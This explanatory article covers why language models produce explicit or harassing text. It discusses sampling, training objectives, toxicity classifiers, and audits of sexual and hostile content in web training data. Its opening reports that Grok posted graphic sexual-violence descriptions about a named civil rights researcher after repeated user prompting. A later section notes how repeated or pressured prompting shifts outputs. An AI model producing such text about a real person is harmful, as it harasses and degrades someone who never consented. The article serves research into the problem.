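# Why language models produce sexually explicit or harassing text under repeated prompting, and how training data shapes it

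## How a language model writes, and what counts as explicit or harassing text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models, and their makers train them to decline many requests for sexual or abusive writing. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted graphic descriptions of sexual violence against a named civil rights researcher after several users prompted it to, as Morrow and Eadicicco reported in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*. How a model picks its words helps explain why it would write such things about a living person and why repeating a request so often works.

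### One word after another

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computing. Given some text, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program running the model picks one token and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The added text is called the continuation.

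In an invented example, a model can continue "The cat slept on the" with only four words: "sofa" (50% probability), "mat" (30%), "roof" (15%) and "piano" (5%). The simplest rule is to always choose the most likely word, so the same request would always produce the same answer, "sofa". Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that developers seldom use this rule because it produces generic, repetitive text. Most systems instead sample, which means they draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so about one answer in twenty would be "piano".

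Developers can adjust how adventurous the draw is through a setting called temperature, written τ. The model first gives each token a raw score u. The program divides every score by τ and then turns the results into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. The effect on the cat example is as follows.

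| Next word | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| mat | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| roof | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| piano | 0.7% | 5% | 12% |

A low temperature makes "piano" rare but still possible. A real vocabulary also has a great many improbable tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that their combined probability is high enough for plain random sampling to pick one fairly often. An odd choice then changes the probabilities of later words. Once "piano" is in the text, words like "lid" and "keys" become more likely because the model is now continuing a sentence about a cat on a piano.

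### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities come from training, and the first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token at each position. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. In the example, the penalty would be about 0.7 if the original text read "sofa" and about 3.0 if it read "piano". Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty.

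Nobody has to label text as good or bad to train a model to predict the next word, because the text itself supplies the correct answer. The model therefore learns from a recipe and a forum insult in the same way. Developers try to remove adult and toxic pages before training, but Jurafsky and Martin describe the filters as faulty and better ones as an open problem.

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text. It will often answer a question because answers tend to follow questions on web pages. Developers turn it into a dependable assistant through post-training. They train the model on hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. They also give it pairs of responses to the same request and train it to produce the one that people or another model preferred. In the textbook's example, a user wants to embezzle money, and one response declines while the other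 starts explaining how. Developers also train many models further on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Refusals come largely from post-training, which makes them more probable. A model generates a refusal token by token, as it does any other text. Companies can put separate filters around a model, but the model itself has no switch that turns a topic off.

Those probabilities also depend on the context, which is all the text the model has been given or has written so far, including instructions, earlier messages and retrieved pages. The context usually begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator that the user does not normally see. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, gave Morrow and Eadicicco the example of a user who asks for cute puppy names. The model receives a much longer text that begins by stating its name and how it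 should behave. The system prompt of one 2025 model, Claude Opus 4, ran to 1,700 words, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Apart from markers that show where it begins and ends, a system prompt is ordinary text, and like the rest of the context, it makes some continuations more likely than others. Riedl added that a few extra words in the system prompt sometimes do almost nothing and sometimes have a huge effect.

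Prompting does not change a model's weights, so a user who keeps asking does not retrain it. Persistence can still work in two ways. A user can make repeated attempts in separate conversations, each of which draws a new response from much the same probabilities. A user can also apply conversational pressure within a single conversation, where earlier messages and the model's replies stay in the context and change the probabilities for what comes next.

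### Three classes of unwelcome text

Understanding the Grok episode requires separating three classes of sexual and abusive writing, which differ mainly in who the text is about and who agreed to it. Discussions of chatbots tend to group them under a word like "inappropriate", which hides these differences.

Sexually explicit text describes sexual acts or bodies graphically. A novelist who asks for a love scene between two invented adults wants something that bookshops sell openly. An operator may still prefer not to supply it, for instance because teenagers use the same service, but the scene itself wrongs nobody. (Sexual text about children falls outside this class altogether, whoever asks for it and for whatever purpose.)

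Hostile text includes insults, threats, slurs and other abuse. A screenwriter may want a vicious quarrel between two characters, and a moderator may want examples of abuse to test a filter. No one receives the insults in either case. Attacks on a whole group are a harder case because they can do harm without naming an individual. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, distinguish hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, from language that is merely rude.

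Harassing text insults, threatens, degrades or sexualises an identifiable person without that person's consent. A small change can bring a request into this class, for example if the novelist's scene features a colleague under her real name, or if the screenwriter's tirade addresses a former partner and is ready to send. The rest of the wording may be identical. A text can also belong to several classes at once. The Grok posts, for example, were explicit, hostile and harassing.

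A man who asks for a merciless birthday speech about himself has consented to it, so the speech is not harassment, however rude it is. But whether a request is acceptable often depends on facts that are missing from the request. A chatbot has only the user's word that he is the subject of the speech, and it usually has no better evidence that a user is an adult, or that a first name in a story belongs to an invented character rather than a classmate.

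*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) makes a similar point about automated moderation with a hypothetical example. An unknown adult tells a thirteen-year-old not to mention their chats to her mother, and an older sibling sends her the same words about a surprise present. Software that judges only the wording has to treat the two messages alike.

### What a toxicity score measures

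Researchers who study thousands or millions of outputs cannot read them all, so they use a classifier, a program that sorts text. For most of the past decade the usual choice was Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Perspective gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. According to Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. They counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

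*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) gives the common interpretation of a toxicity score of 0.7, that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. Gehman and colleagues also treated the score as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated it, that is, adjusted it to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues reject this interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real forum resembles. Their objection is strong, since the probability implied by a score depends heavily on how common toxic comments are. Suppose that 0.7 is exactly right for the evenly split collection, so that a comment with this score is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as typical of toxic comments as of harmless ones. On a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, the same score would imply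 a probability of only about 11%. The score is therefore safer for ranking comments than for estimating how many readers would find one toxic.

The classifier has some value for ranking texts. Gehman and colleagues checked it by hand and agreed with its classification of 88 of 100 web documents and 80 of 100 passages written by GPT-2, a model from 2019. The correlation with their judgements was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 passages. The classifier therefore did worse on machine-written text, the material later researchers most wanted to use it on.

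Perspective's mistakes also follow a pattern. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) repeats the best-known criticism, that Perspective relies on surface features such as swearwords and so raises many false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues recount the results of HateCheck, a 2021 test suite, on which four systems, including two commercial moderation services, classified harmless profanity almost perfectly. The same systems were right in only about 18% to 40% of cases where members of a group used a slur about themselves in a friendly way. The profanity result does not refute this criticism of Perspective's toxicity score, however, because HateCheck tests whether systems can identify hateful sentences, and a sentence can be rude without being hateful.

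Mentions of minorities are a firmer example of harmless text being scored as toxic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which a significant number of prominent American drag queens had Twitter accounts that scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Mock insults among friends probably account for much of that.

Classifiers also wrongly flag text in African American English. Sabadin and colleagues describe work from 2019 in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. The problem came partly from the people who labelled the data, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect. Changing the threshold for flagging a post does not solve the problem. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots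 how often one toxicity model wrongly flagged harmless posts, and the rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes.

Classifiers can also miss real cruelty. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which relies on background knowledge instead of openly hateful words. They also report that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A courteous paragraph that insinuates something degrading about a named woman contains little for such a classifier to detect.

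A toxicity score does not directly measure sexual explicitness or harassment. Hartmann and colleagues list toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and identity attack among Perspective's outputs, but not sexual explicitness, and a graphic love scene need not be rude to anyone. For harassment, the problem is that Perspective scores a short text in isolation, without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. Its scores therefore cannot establish whether a name belongs to a real person or whether that person consented. When an experiment reports that a model's toxicity scores rose, we can conclude only that its text became ruder, in the classifier's sense of the word.

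Comparing Perspective scores across years requires extra care because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored the prompts of Gehman and colleagues with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Developers have also used Perspective in a circular way, to filter training data and then to grade the models trained on what was left. Hartmann and colleagues argue that an error in the filtering then looks like success in the grading.

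According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February, so only existing users can still run it. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and uses the same concept of toxicity. Newer guard models, which are language models trained to moderate text, let the operator define harm in the prompt. That definition could in principle cover explicit or harassing text directly, though the result then depends on who writes it. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online-safety company, tested how well five open systems, including two current guard models, could tell harmful messages from harmless lookalikes in eleven languages. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

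## How much sexual and hostile text the training data holds

Researchers who audited web text used to train language models found sexual material on roughly 0.5% to 2.5% of pages. Their figures for hostile text range from 0.2% to more than 16%, mainly because they used different detectors. The audits cover public collections and the training data of two older models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, but not the training data of any current commercial model, such as Grok.

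### From a crawl to a collection

Many collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An automatic program called a crawler copies the pages, and a new version appears every month. The version from late 2020 held 2.6 billion pages, as Luccioni and Viviano (2021) report in *What's in the Box?*

Developers then clean the archive. A well-documented example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Its developers took the April 2019 version of Common Crawl and kept pages that a language detector rated as English with a probability of at least 99%. They dropped lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, which removes menus and buttons. They also dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Developers often delete duplicates and near-duplicates too, so that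 a text on hundreds of sites does not count hundreds of times.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with less filtered versions. There were 1.1 billion English pages before cleaning, 395 million after every step except the word list, and 365 million after the word list was also applied. The list removed about 8% of the pages that had survived the other steps, but those pages held 21% of the text. On average, they were more than three times as long as the pages that stayed. This is predictable, since the filter rejects a whole page for a single listed word and a long page has more chances to contain one.

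### What each filter catches and misses

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their data in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025). They also ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They looked only at passages that named a person they could find in a database, so their percentages do not describe the web as a whole.

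The filter that needs the least computation is a blocklist of web addresses, which rejects pages from known adult sites without examining the text. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building training collections, includes a similar rule that rejects pages with pornographic terms in their addresses. Such rules miss unwanted text on sites that look respectable. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a page from a Chinese news site in mC4, the multilingual version of C4. Most of the page was ordinary, but spam filled the top and bottom, and one gambling phrase appeared 67 times.

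A word list is checked against the text itself, so the results depend on which words are on the list. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the list used to filter C4 mostly matched sexual words. A second list, from a hate speech database, mostly matched words about ethnicity and sexuality, but its five most frequent matches included the harmless phrase "married to". Both lists match a slur whether the text uses it or discusses it. Dodge and colleagues found that filtering with C4's list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities.

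C4's word list also removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women, compared with 2.3% for Western men. Part of that gap reflects the list's purpose, because among Western women, pornographic actor was the occupation that word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often. But the list rejects whole pages, so it also discards any ordinary biography or interview that contains one of its words.

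Quality filters compare each page with writing that developers consider good, often Wikipedia. Some use a language model trained on that writing to score each page by its perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Luccioni and Viviano used perplexity to divide 5.8 million pages into thirds. Keeping only the third with the lowest perplexity would cut the share of pages with ten or more sexual words from 0.73% to 0.08%, but the share with ten or more hateful terms would barely change, from 1.16% to 1.17%. This is likely because many adult pages are strings of keywords, while a racist essay can be grammatical.

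Stranisci and Hardmeier got a similar result with a different kind of quality filter, a classifier trained to distinguish good documents from random web pages. With Wikipedia as the good examples, the filter kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. A stricter version, based on pages that Reddit users had recommended, kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the harmful ones, which raised the harmful share of the remaining text by about a quarter.

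Toxicity classifiers are meant to catch the hostile language that these methods miss. Perspective limits how many requests it accepts, which makes it impractical for billions of documents. *Data, Data Everywhere* therefore describes a substitute that imitates it. On 50,000 documents, the substitute's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's, so it probably repeats many of Perspective's errors, including those on dialect and on mentions of minorities. Results from other classifiers differ from Perspective's and from one another. In the same samples, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Perspective flagged 459 sentences, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a third classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check matched only 36% of the third classifier's choices.

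### What the audits measured

Several teams have used such detectors to measure how much unwanted text a collection contains. Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective on WebText, the training data of GPT-2, and on OpenWebText, a public recreation of it. Each holds about eight million documents that Reddit users linked to.

Luccioni and Viviano checked their Common Crawl sample for hate speech with two classifiers and a list of hateful terms. By the list, a page counted as hateful if it had at least three matches. For sexual text they used only a word list, because they found no ready-made classifier. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports toxicity classifier results for ten collections.

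In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues took one million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer public collection. They used GPT-4o to separate pages that promote or contain harmful material from pages that merely discuss it, such as sex education or news about extremists. On 491 pages labelled by experts, GPT-4o identified 87% of the harmful sexual pages but only 61% of the harmful pages with hate or violence.

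In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported scoring a 10% sample of the model's training data with HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier. The company scored each line of a document and averaged the scores.

| Collection | Source | Detector | Toxic or hateful | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | Gehman and colleagues | Perspective, 0.5 or higher | 4.3% | – |
| OpenWebText | Gehman and colleagues | Perspective, 0.5 or higher | 2.1% | – |
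| OpenWebText | *What's In My Big Data?* | toxicity classifier | 16.5% | – |
| C4 | *What's In My Big Data?* | toxicity classifier | 5.8% | – |
| Common Crawl | Luccioni and Viviano | two classifiers and word lists | 4.0% to 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Common Crawl | Mendu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| C4 | Mendu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | Mendu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.3% | 0.9% |
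| Llama 2's English data | *Llama 2* | HateBERT, average over lines | 0.2% | – |

The two figures for OpenWebText differ by a factor of eight. The classifier behind the higher one also flagged 10.5% of S2ORC, a collection of academic papers, which is nearly twice its rate for C4. Academic papers are unlikely to contain more hostile text than web pages, so false positives probably account for much of what it flags.

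For Common Crawl, the estimates of hateful pages differ even more, from 0.2% to 6.4%. Mendu and colleagues counted only pages that promote hatred or violence, while counts based on a word list also include pages that quote or debate it. Correcting for the pages GPT-4o missed would raise the 0.2% only to about 0.3%, so its misses cannot explain the gap. The estimates also depend on the threshold. In Luccioni and Viviano's sample, 17.8% of pages contained at least one hateful term, 6.4% at least three and 1.2% at least ten. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024), which documents an open Chinese collection, counts a text as toxic only if its toxicity score is above 0.99.

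Meta's figure is low partly because each page's score is the average of its lines' scores. If ten lines of a 100-line forum page are abusive and score 0.95, and the rest score 0.02, the page averages 0.11 and does not count as toxic. The classifier was also trained on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, so its scores reveal little about insults to individuals or about pornography.

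Comparisons within one study are more reliable because they use the same detector. Mendu and colleagues found harmful sexual material on 2.2% of Common Crawl pages and 0.5% of C4 pages, but the share of pages promoting hate or violence was no lower in C4. Together with Luccioni and Viviano's perplexity result, this is good evidence that the usual filters remove sexual text much better than hostile text.

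The sexual text that remains is also often subtler. Explicit pornography dominated the sexual pages from Common Crawl, but about half of the sexual material in C4 and FineWeb was text such as racy descriptions that sexualise people. This subtler text is closer to harassment than a list of pornographic video titles is, and it contains fewer of the words that filters look for. Sexual and hostile text also overlap. Many of the pages that one of Luccioni and Viviano's hate-speech classifiers flagged were adult pages that described violence against particular ethnic groups.

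Even a small percentage of a large dataset is a lot of text. If 0.5% of C4's pages contain harmful sexual material, that is about 1.8 million pages.

### Reddit links and 4chan posts

Some of the hostile text can be traced to links shared on Reddit, where users post in topical communities called subreddits. Gehman and colleagues matched the web addresses in OpenWebText with Reddit records. At least 3% of the documents had been linked in subreddits that Reddit had banned or had quarantined, meaning that only users who asked for access could see them. These documents were more toxic than those linked in other subreddits.

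WebText has no public list of addresses, so Gehman and colleagues could check only the documents it shares with OpenWebText, a public imitation. Links to at least 63,000 of those documents had appeared in banned or quarantined subreddits, including about 40,000 in the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 in the banned r/WhiteRights. OpenAI had used a blocklist of sexually explicit and offensive subreddits when it built WebText, yet WebText was twice as toxic as OpenWebText by Perspective's measure. These figures cover the linked pages, many of them news articles, but not what Reddit users wrote about them.

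Posts taken directly from a forum can be far more hostile than the web text in C4. In 2020 Papasavva and colleagues published a large collection of posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board with few restrictions on what users write. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, treated this collection as almost completely toxic and C4 as almost completely clean, so that they could mix the two in controlled amounts. Both labels are simplifications, since some 4chan posts are harmless and the audit by Mendu and colleagues found some kind of harmful material on 2.1% of C4's pages. In their largest mixture, Li and colleagues added more than five billion tokens of 4chan text, so a single website supplied text equal to over 3% of the size of C4.

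### Pornographic phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training data, but they can read the vocabulary of its models. Soon after GPT-4o appeared in 2024, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, pointed out that many of its Chinese tokens were phrases from pornography, gambling sites and spam. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) recounts a report by the journalist Zeyi Yang in which Cai took the phrases as a sign that OpenAI had not properly cleaned its Chinese data.

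Developers usually build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A program counts all neighbouring pairs of units in a large sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The Chinese for "free video", for instance, has four characters, two for each word. The program typically joins the characters of each word first, then joins the two words only if that pair becomes the most frequent one left in the sample. A rare phrase doesn't become the most frequent pair before the vocabulary is full, so a long phrase with its own token must have been common in the sample.

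Zhang and colleagues asked six experts to label every Chinese token of more than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The experts judged 773 of these long tokens, or 46.6%, to be polluted. Of all the long tokens, 27.7% concerned online gambling and 13.2% adult content. Later OpenAI models, including GPT-5, use the same vocabulary. In the vocabulary of the Chinese company DeepSeek, only 17 long tokens, or 0.17%, were polluted. These percentages are shares of the long tokens in a vocabulary, not of the training data, because each token counts once however often it occurs.

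The vocabulary may also come from different text than the model is trained on, since a developer could build it from a raw sample and then clean the data before training. GPT-4o repeated polluted tokens correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 96% for normal Chinese tokens, which would make sense if the phrases were rare in its training data. The result also fits the explanation that Zhang and colleagues favour, that the phrases were common in pretraining but missing from later training.

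Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much polluted text GPT-4o was trained on. Tokens are numbered roughly in order of frequency, and in public collections, frequency falls approximately in a straight line as the token number rises when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. They used this relationship to estimate frequencies from token numbers. When they tested the method on mC4, they estimated that 3.1% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with a true figure of 2.1%.

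Zhang and colleagues estimated from a GPT-4o token, the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into a public collection at that rate, the name received token number 181,497, close to its actual number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946. This result is consistent with the estimate, but other mixtures of text might produce the same number. Zhang and colleagues call the estimate speculation, and only OpenAI could confirm it.

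### What developers disclose

Anyone can audit C4, FineWeb and several newer and larger collections because their text is public. One of these, Nemotron-CC (2025), contains seven trillion tokens, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Such collections show what text a developer can start with, but not which parts a company used, what it removed or what it added from private sources.

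Besides the toxicity figure, Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 2 on no data from users of its own products and left out some sites with a lot of personal information. It chose not to filter for toxicity, partly to avoid accidentally removing some demographic groups from the data and partly to keep the model useful for detecting hate speech. Meta did not publish a list of its sources or a measurement of sexual material.

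Other companies disclosed less in the reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed. Google's Gemini report mentions filtering harmful content under the company's own policies but does not describe the method. The survey lists ten models whose reports do not mention such filtering, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-2. A company may filter its data without mentioning it, so the list is better evidence of how open companies are than of what their data contains. *Dolma* (2024), which documents another open collection, states that the public knew "next to nothing" about Claude's pretraining data at the time.

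The survey dates from March 2025, four months before Grok's posts about the civil rights researcher, so it doesn't cover what xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed about later models. The quantities that matter most for Grok are the amounts of sexual text and forum text in its training data, and the number of posts from X, the social network where Grok replies to users. None of the audits or surveys gives any of these figures.

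## How training text becomes the likely continuation

Hostile text can make up a tiny share of the training data and still be the most likely continuation of a particular sentence. Pretraining pushes a model to match how often each continuation follows a given context in its data, and some openings occur mainly in pornography, quarrels or abuse. Experiments on base models broadly fit this account, although most measure rudeness and few measure sexual text.

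### What the loss rewards

The loss is the sum of the model's logarithmic penalties for every prediction in a text. For a text with tokens z₁ to z_T, it is

L = −Σₜ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each term depends on all the text before that token.

A short context usually occurs many times in a large collection of text, with different tokens after it. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that calls a woman excellent at her role and could continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother". No single word is right every time, so the model has to divide its probability among the possible words.

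Suppose that an opening occurs n times and a hostile word follows it k times. If the model gives that word a probability of q and all other words together 1 − q, its total penalty for these predictions is

−k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero. That requires k/q = (n − k)/(1 − q), which gives q = k/n. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model gives the hostile word a probability equal to the fraction of times that word followed the opening in the data. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same result for any number of possible next tokens.

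Thrampoulidis extends this to a whole collection by splitting the average loss into two parts:

average loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence

Training cannot reduce the entropy, which is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and it is zero only if they match after every context. When the average loss on the training text falls, the model's probabilities have therefore moved closer, on average, to those frequencies.

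No real model exactly matches how often each word follows each context in its training text. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never produces a zero, so a word that never followed a context in training still keeps a small probability there. Models also have too few weights to match the frequencies for every context. According to *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024), the number of contexts for which a model can always match any given set of frequencies is at most its number of weights divided by one less than its vocabulary size. For a model with 70 billion weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most about 700,000 contexts. The C4 dataset has far more, because it contains 365 million pages and almost every position on a page has its own context.

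A model can continue a sentence that nobody has written before because it generalises from similar contexts. It converts each context into a list of numbers and calculates the scores for the next token from that list, so contexts with similar lists get similar predictions. If a user's exact words are new but resemble the start of many abusive posts in the training data, the model will give abusive continuations a higher probability.

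### From 2% of the collection to 60% of the continuations

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 documents, 20 are hostile. A certain phrase appears in 12 of the hostile documents and 8 of the others, once in each. The text after the phrase is hostile in those 12 hostile documents and harmless in the other 8. Hostile documents make up 2% of the collection, but hostile text follows the phrase in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%.

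The formula above gives the total penalty for a given prediction about what follows those 20 occurrences. It treats each continuation as a single choice between hostile and harmless.

| Probability given to hostile text | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| 2% | 47.1 |
| 30% | 17.3 |
| 60% | 13.5 |
| 90% | 19.7 |

A model that used the overall share of hostile documents as its prediction would have the highest penalty in the table. Training would push it towards a 60% probability of hostile text after this phrase, while its output after most other phrases stayed harmless. Adding 1,000 harmless documents without the phrase would halve the hostile share of the collection to 1%, but hostile text would still follow the phrase 60% of the time.

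The overall share of sexual or harassing text in the training data still has some influence, since a model needs enough examples to learn a pattern. But it is a poor guide to how a model will continue a particular opening, which limits what we can conclude from the audits of C4 or Common Crawl. An audit that finds hate on 0.3% of pages doesn't measure how often an insult on those pages is followed by another.

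The opening also indicates what kind of document the model is continuing. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes Gopher, a base model from the AI company DeepMind. When its developers gave Gopher a short question with no further context, it produced a first-person story, text resembling a blog post, and a list of more questions. All of these are plausible continuations on the web, where a question is often the first line of a personal essay.

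### Sentence openings from the web

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues tested how much the opening matters. They cut about 100,000 English sentences from OpenWebText in half and gave the first half of each to a model. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening and scored them with Perspective. At each step they sampled only from the most likely tokens, those that together held 90% of the probability.

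They did this with GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of the CTRL model. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more for toxicity.

| Model | After non-toxic openings | After toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web setting | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 44% | 82% |

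Without any opening, the figure for GPT-2 was 33%. These figures measure how often at least one of 25 attempts produced toxic text, so a single attempt is much less likely to do so. The increase from 33% to 48% to 88% is what the frequency argument predicts, because GPT-2 produced toxic text more often as its openings became more toxic, though its weights stayed the same.

The figures for non-toxic openings are less alarming than they look because the sentences were not typical. Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, so about half of the sentences were toxic as a whole. Only about 22,000 of the openings were toxic by themselves, so at least a third of the non-toxic openings must be the first half of a toxic sentence. GPT-2's 48% is therefore a poor guide to how the model continues ordinary harmless writing, since the figure partly reflects openings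 that contain nothing rude but often lead to something rude.

For 1,225 of the openings, all five models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these openings were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to include an opening quotation mark or the first words of a stock expression that often ends in a swearword. Such an opening contains nothing for a classifier to flag, but the model has learned from its training text how the expression usually ends.

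In the original sentences, the toxicity of the two halves had a slight negative correlation (−0.08). People did not follow toxic openings with especially toxic endings, but the models did, which seems to contradict the frequency argument. The way the sentences were selected probably explains the human result. A sentence with a mild opening could reach the top quarters of the toxicity scale only if its ending was toxic, which made human endings after mild openings look more toxic than they usually are. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model, gives the same explanation.

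The toxicity of GLaM's continuations closely followed that of the prompts, which its developers took as a sign that a prompt can influence a language model too strongly. The comparison with human writers cannot show whether models follow toxic prompts more closely than people do, because that would require sentences drawn at random from the web.

Copying from the opening may also contribute. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 used more profanity when the opening contained more of it, though the correlation was weak (0.17). The model also tended to repeat mentions of social groups, slightly more so for minorities than for majorities. Copying fits the frequency argument, since people repeat words within a text and a model that does the same predicts their text better. However, at least 2.3 million documents appear in both GPT-2's training data and OpenWebText, the source of the openings,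 so GPT-2 may have seen some of the test sentences during training.

### What CTRL's Wikipedia setting shows

CTRL's developers trained it on several collections, including Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books, and put a code at the start of each training text to identify its source. A user can put the same code at the start of the context to ask for text of that kind. When given only the Wikipedia code, CTRL's worst outputs were much less toxic than those of the other models. The difference almost disappeared when Gehman and colleagues added sentence openings. With the Wikipedia code, 82% of toxic openings led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 85% with the web code.

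Gehman and colleagues describe this setting inconsistently. In their method, they describe a single model with two codes, and their appendix lists its mixed training data. When they discuss the results, they write that the model had been trained only on Wikipedia. The first description is more detailed and fits how the codes work, so the result is not evidence that a model can learn hostile language from Wikipedia alone.

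Two parts of the context can favor different continuations. The Wikipedia code makes encyclopedic text more likely, but half of an abusive sentence is strong evidence that the rest will be abusive too. The training data can't have contained many abusive sentences after the Wikipedia code, so the model probably relied on what it had learned from other web text.

Training data still affected how toxic the output was. GPT-1, which was trained on about 7,000 books, had the most toxic output in the test and produced toxic text in fewer attempts than the other models when given no opening text. Gehman and colleagues found that 9.1% of a sample of sentences from GPT-1's training books were toxic, compared with 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training data. Because one figure counts sentences and the other counts whole documents, the gap between the two collections is uncertain.

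### Why replies agree with offensive comments

How often a kind of statement appears in a text collection depends on who chose to write as well as on what people think. This matters most for conversations, because people who read a comment and don't reply leave no text for a model to learn from.

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this with a set of 2,000 Reddit conversations called ToxiChat. They drew half at random and half from conversations whose last comment a classifier had flagged as offensive. They then had GPT-3 and DialoGPT each generate a further reply to every conversation. Microsoft had trained DialoGPT on 147 million Reddit conversations after removing those with offensive phrases. Five paid workers judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with the earlier ones.

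People agreed with the comment in 42% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of their replies to safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. Both models were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

A hypothetical example shows how strong that effect could be. Suppose that 100 people read an offensive comment and only 10 agree with it. If 5 of those 10 and 7 of the other 90 reply, then 5 of the 12 replies, or 42%, express agreement. A model trained on the thread would learn the 42% rate, although only 10% of the readers agreed. Baheti and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other causes are possible. For instance, offensive comments may be more common in communities whose members already share views.

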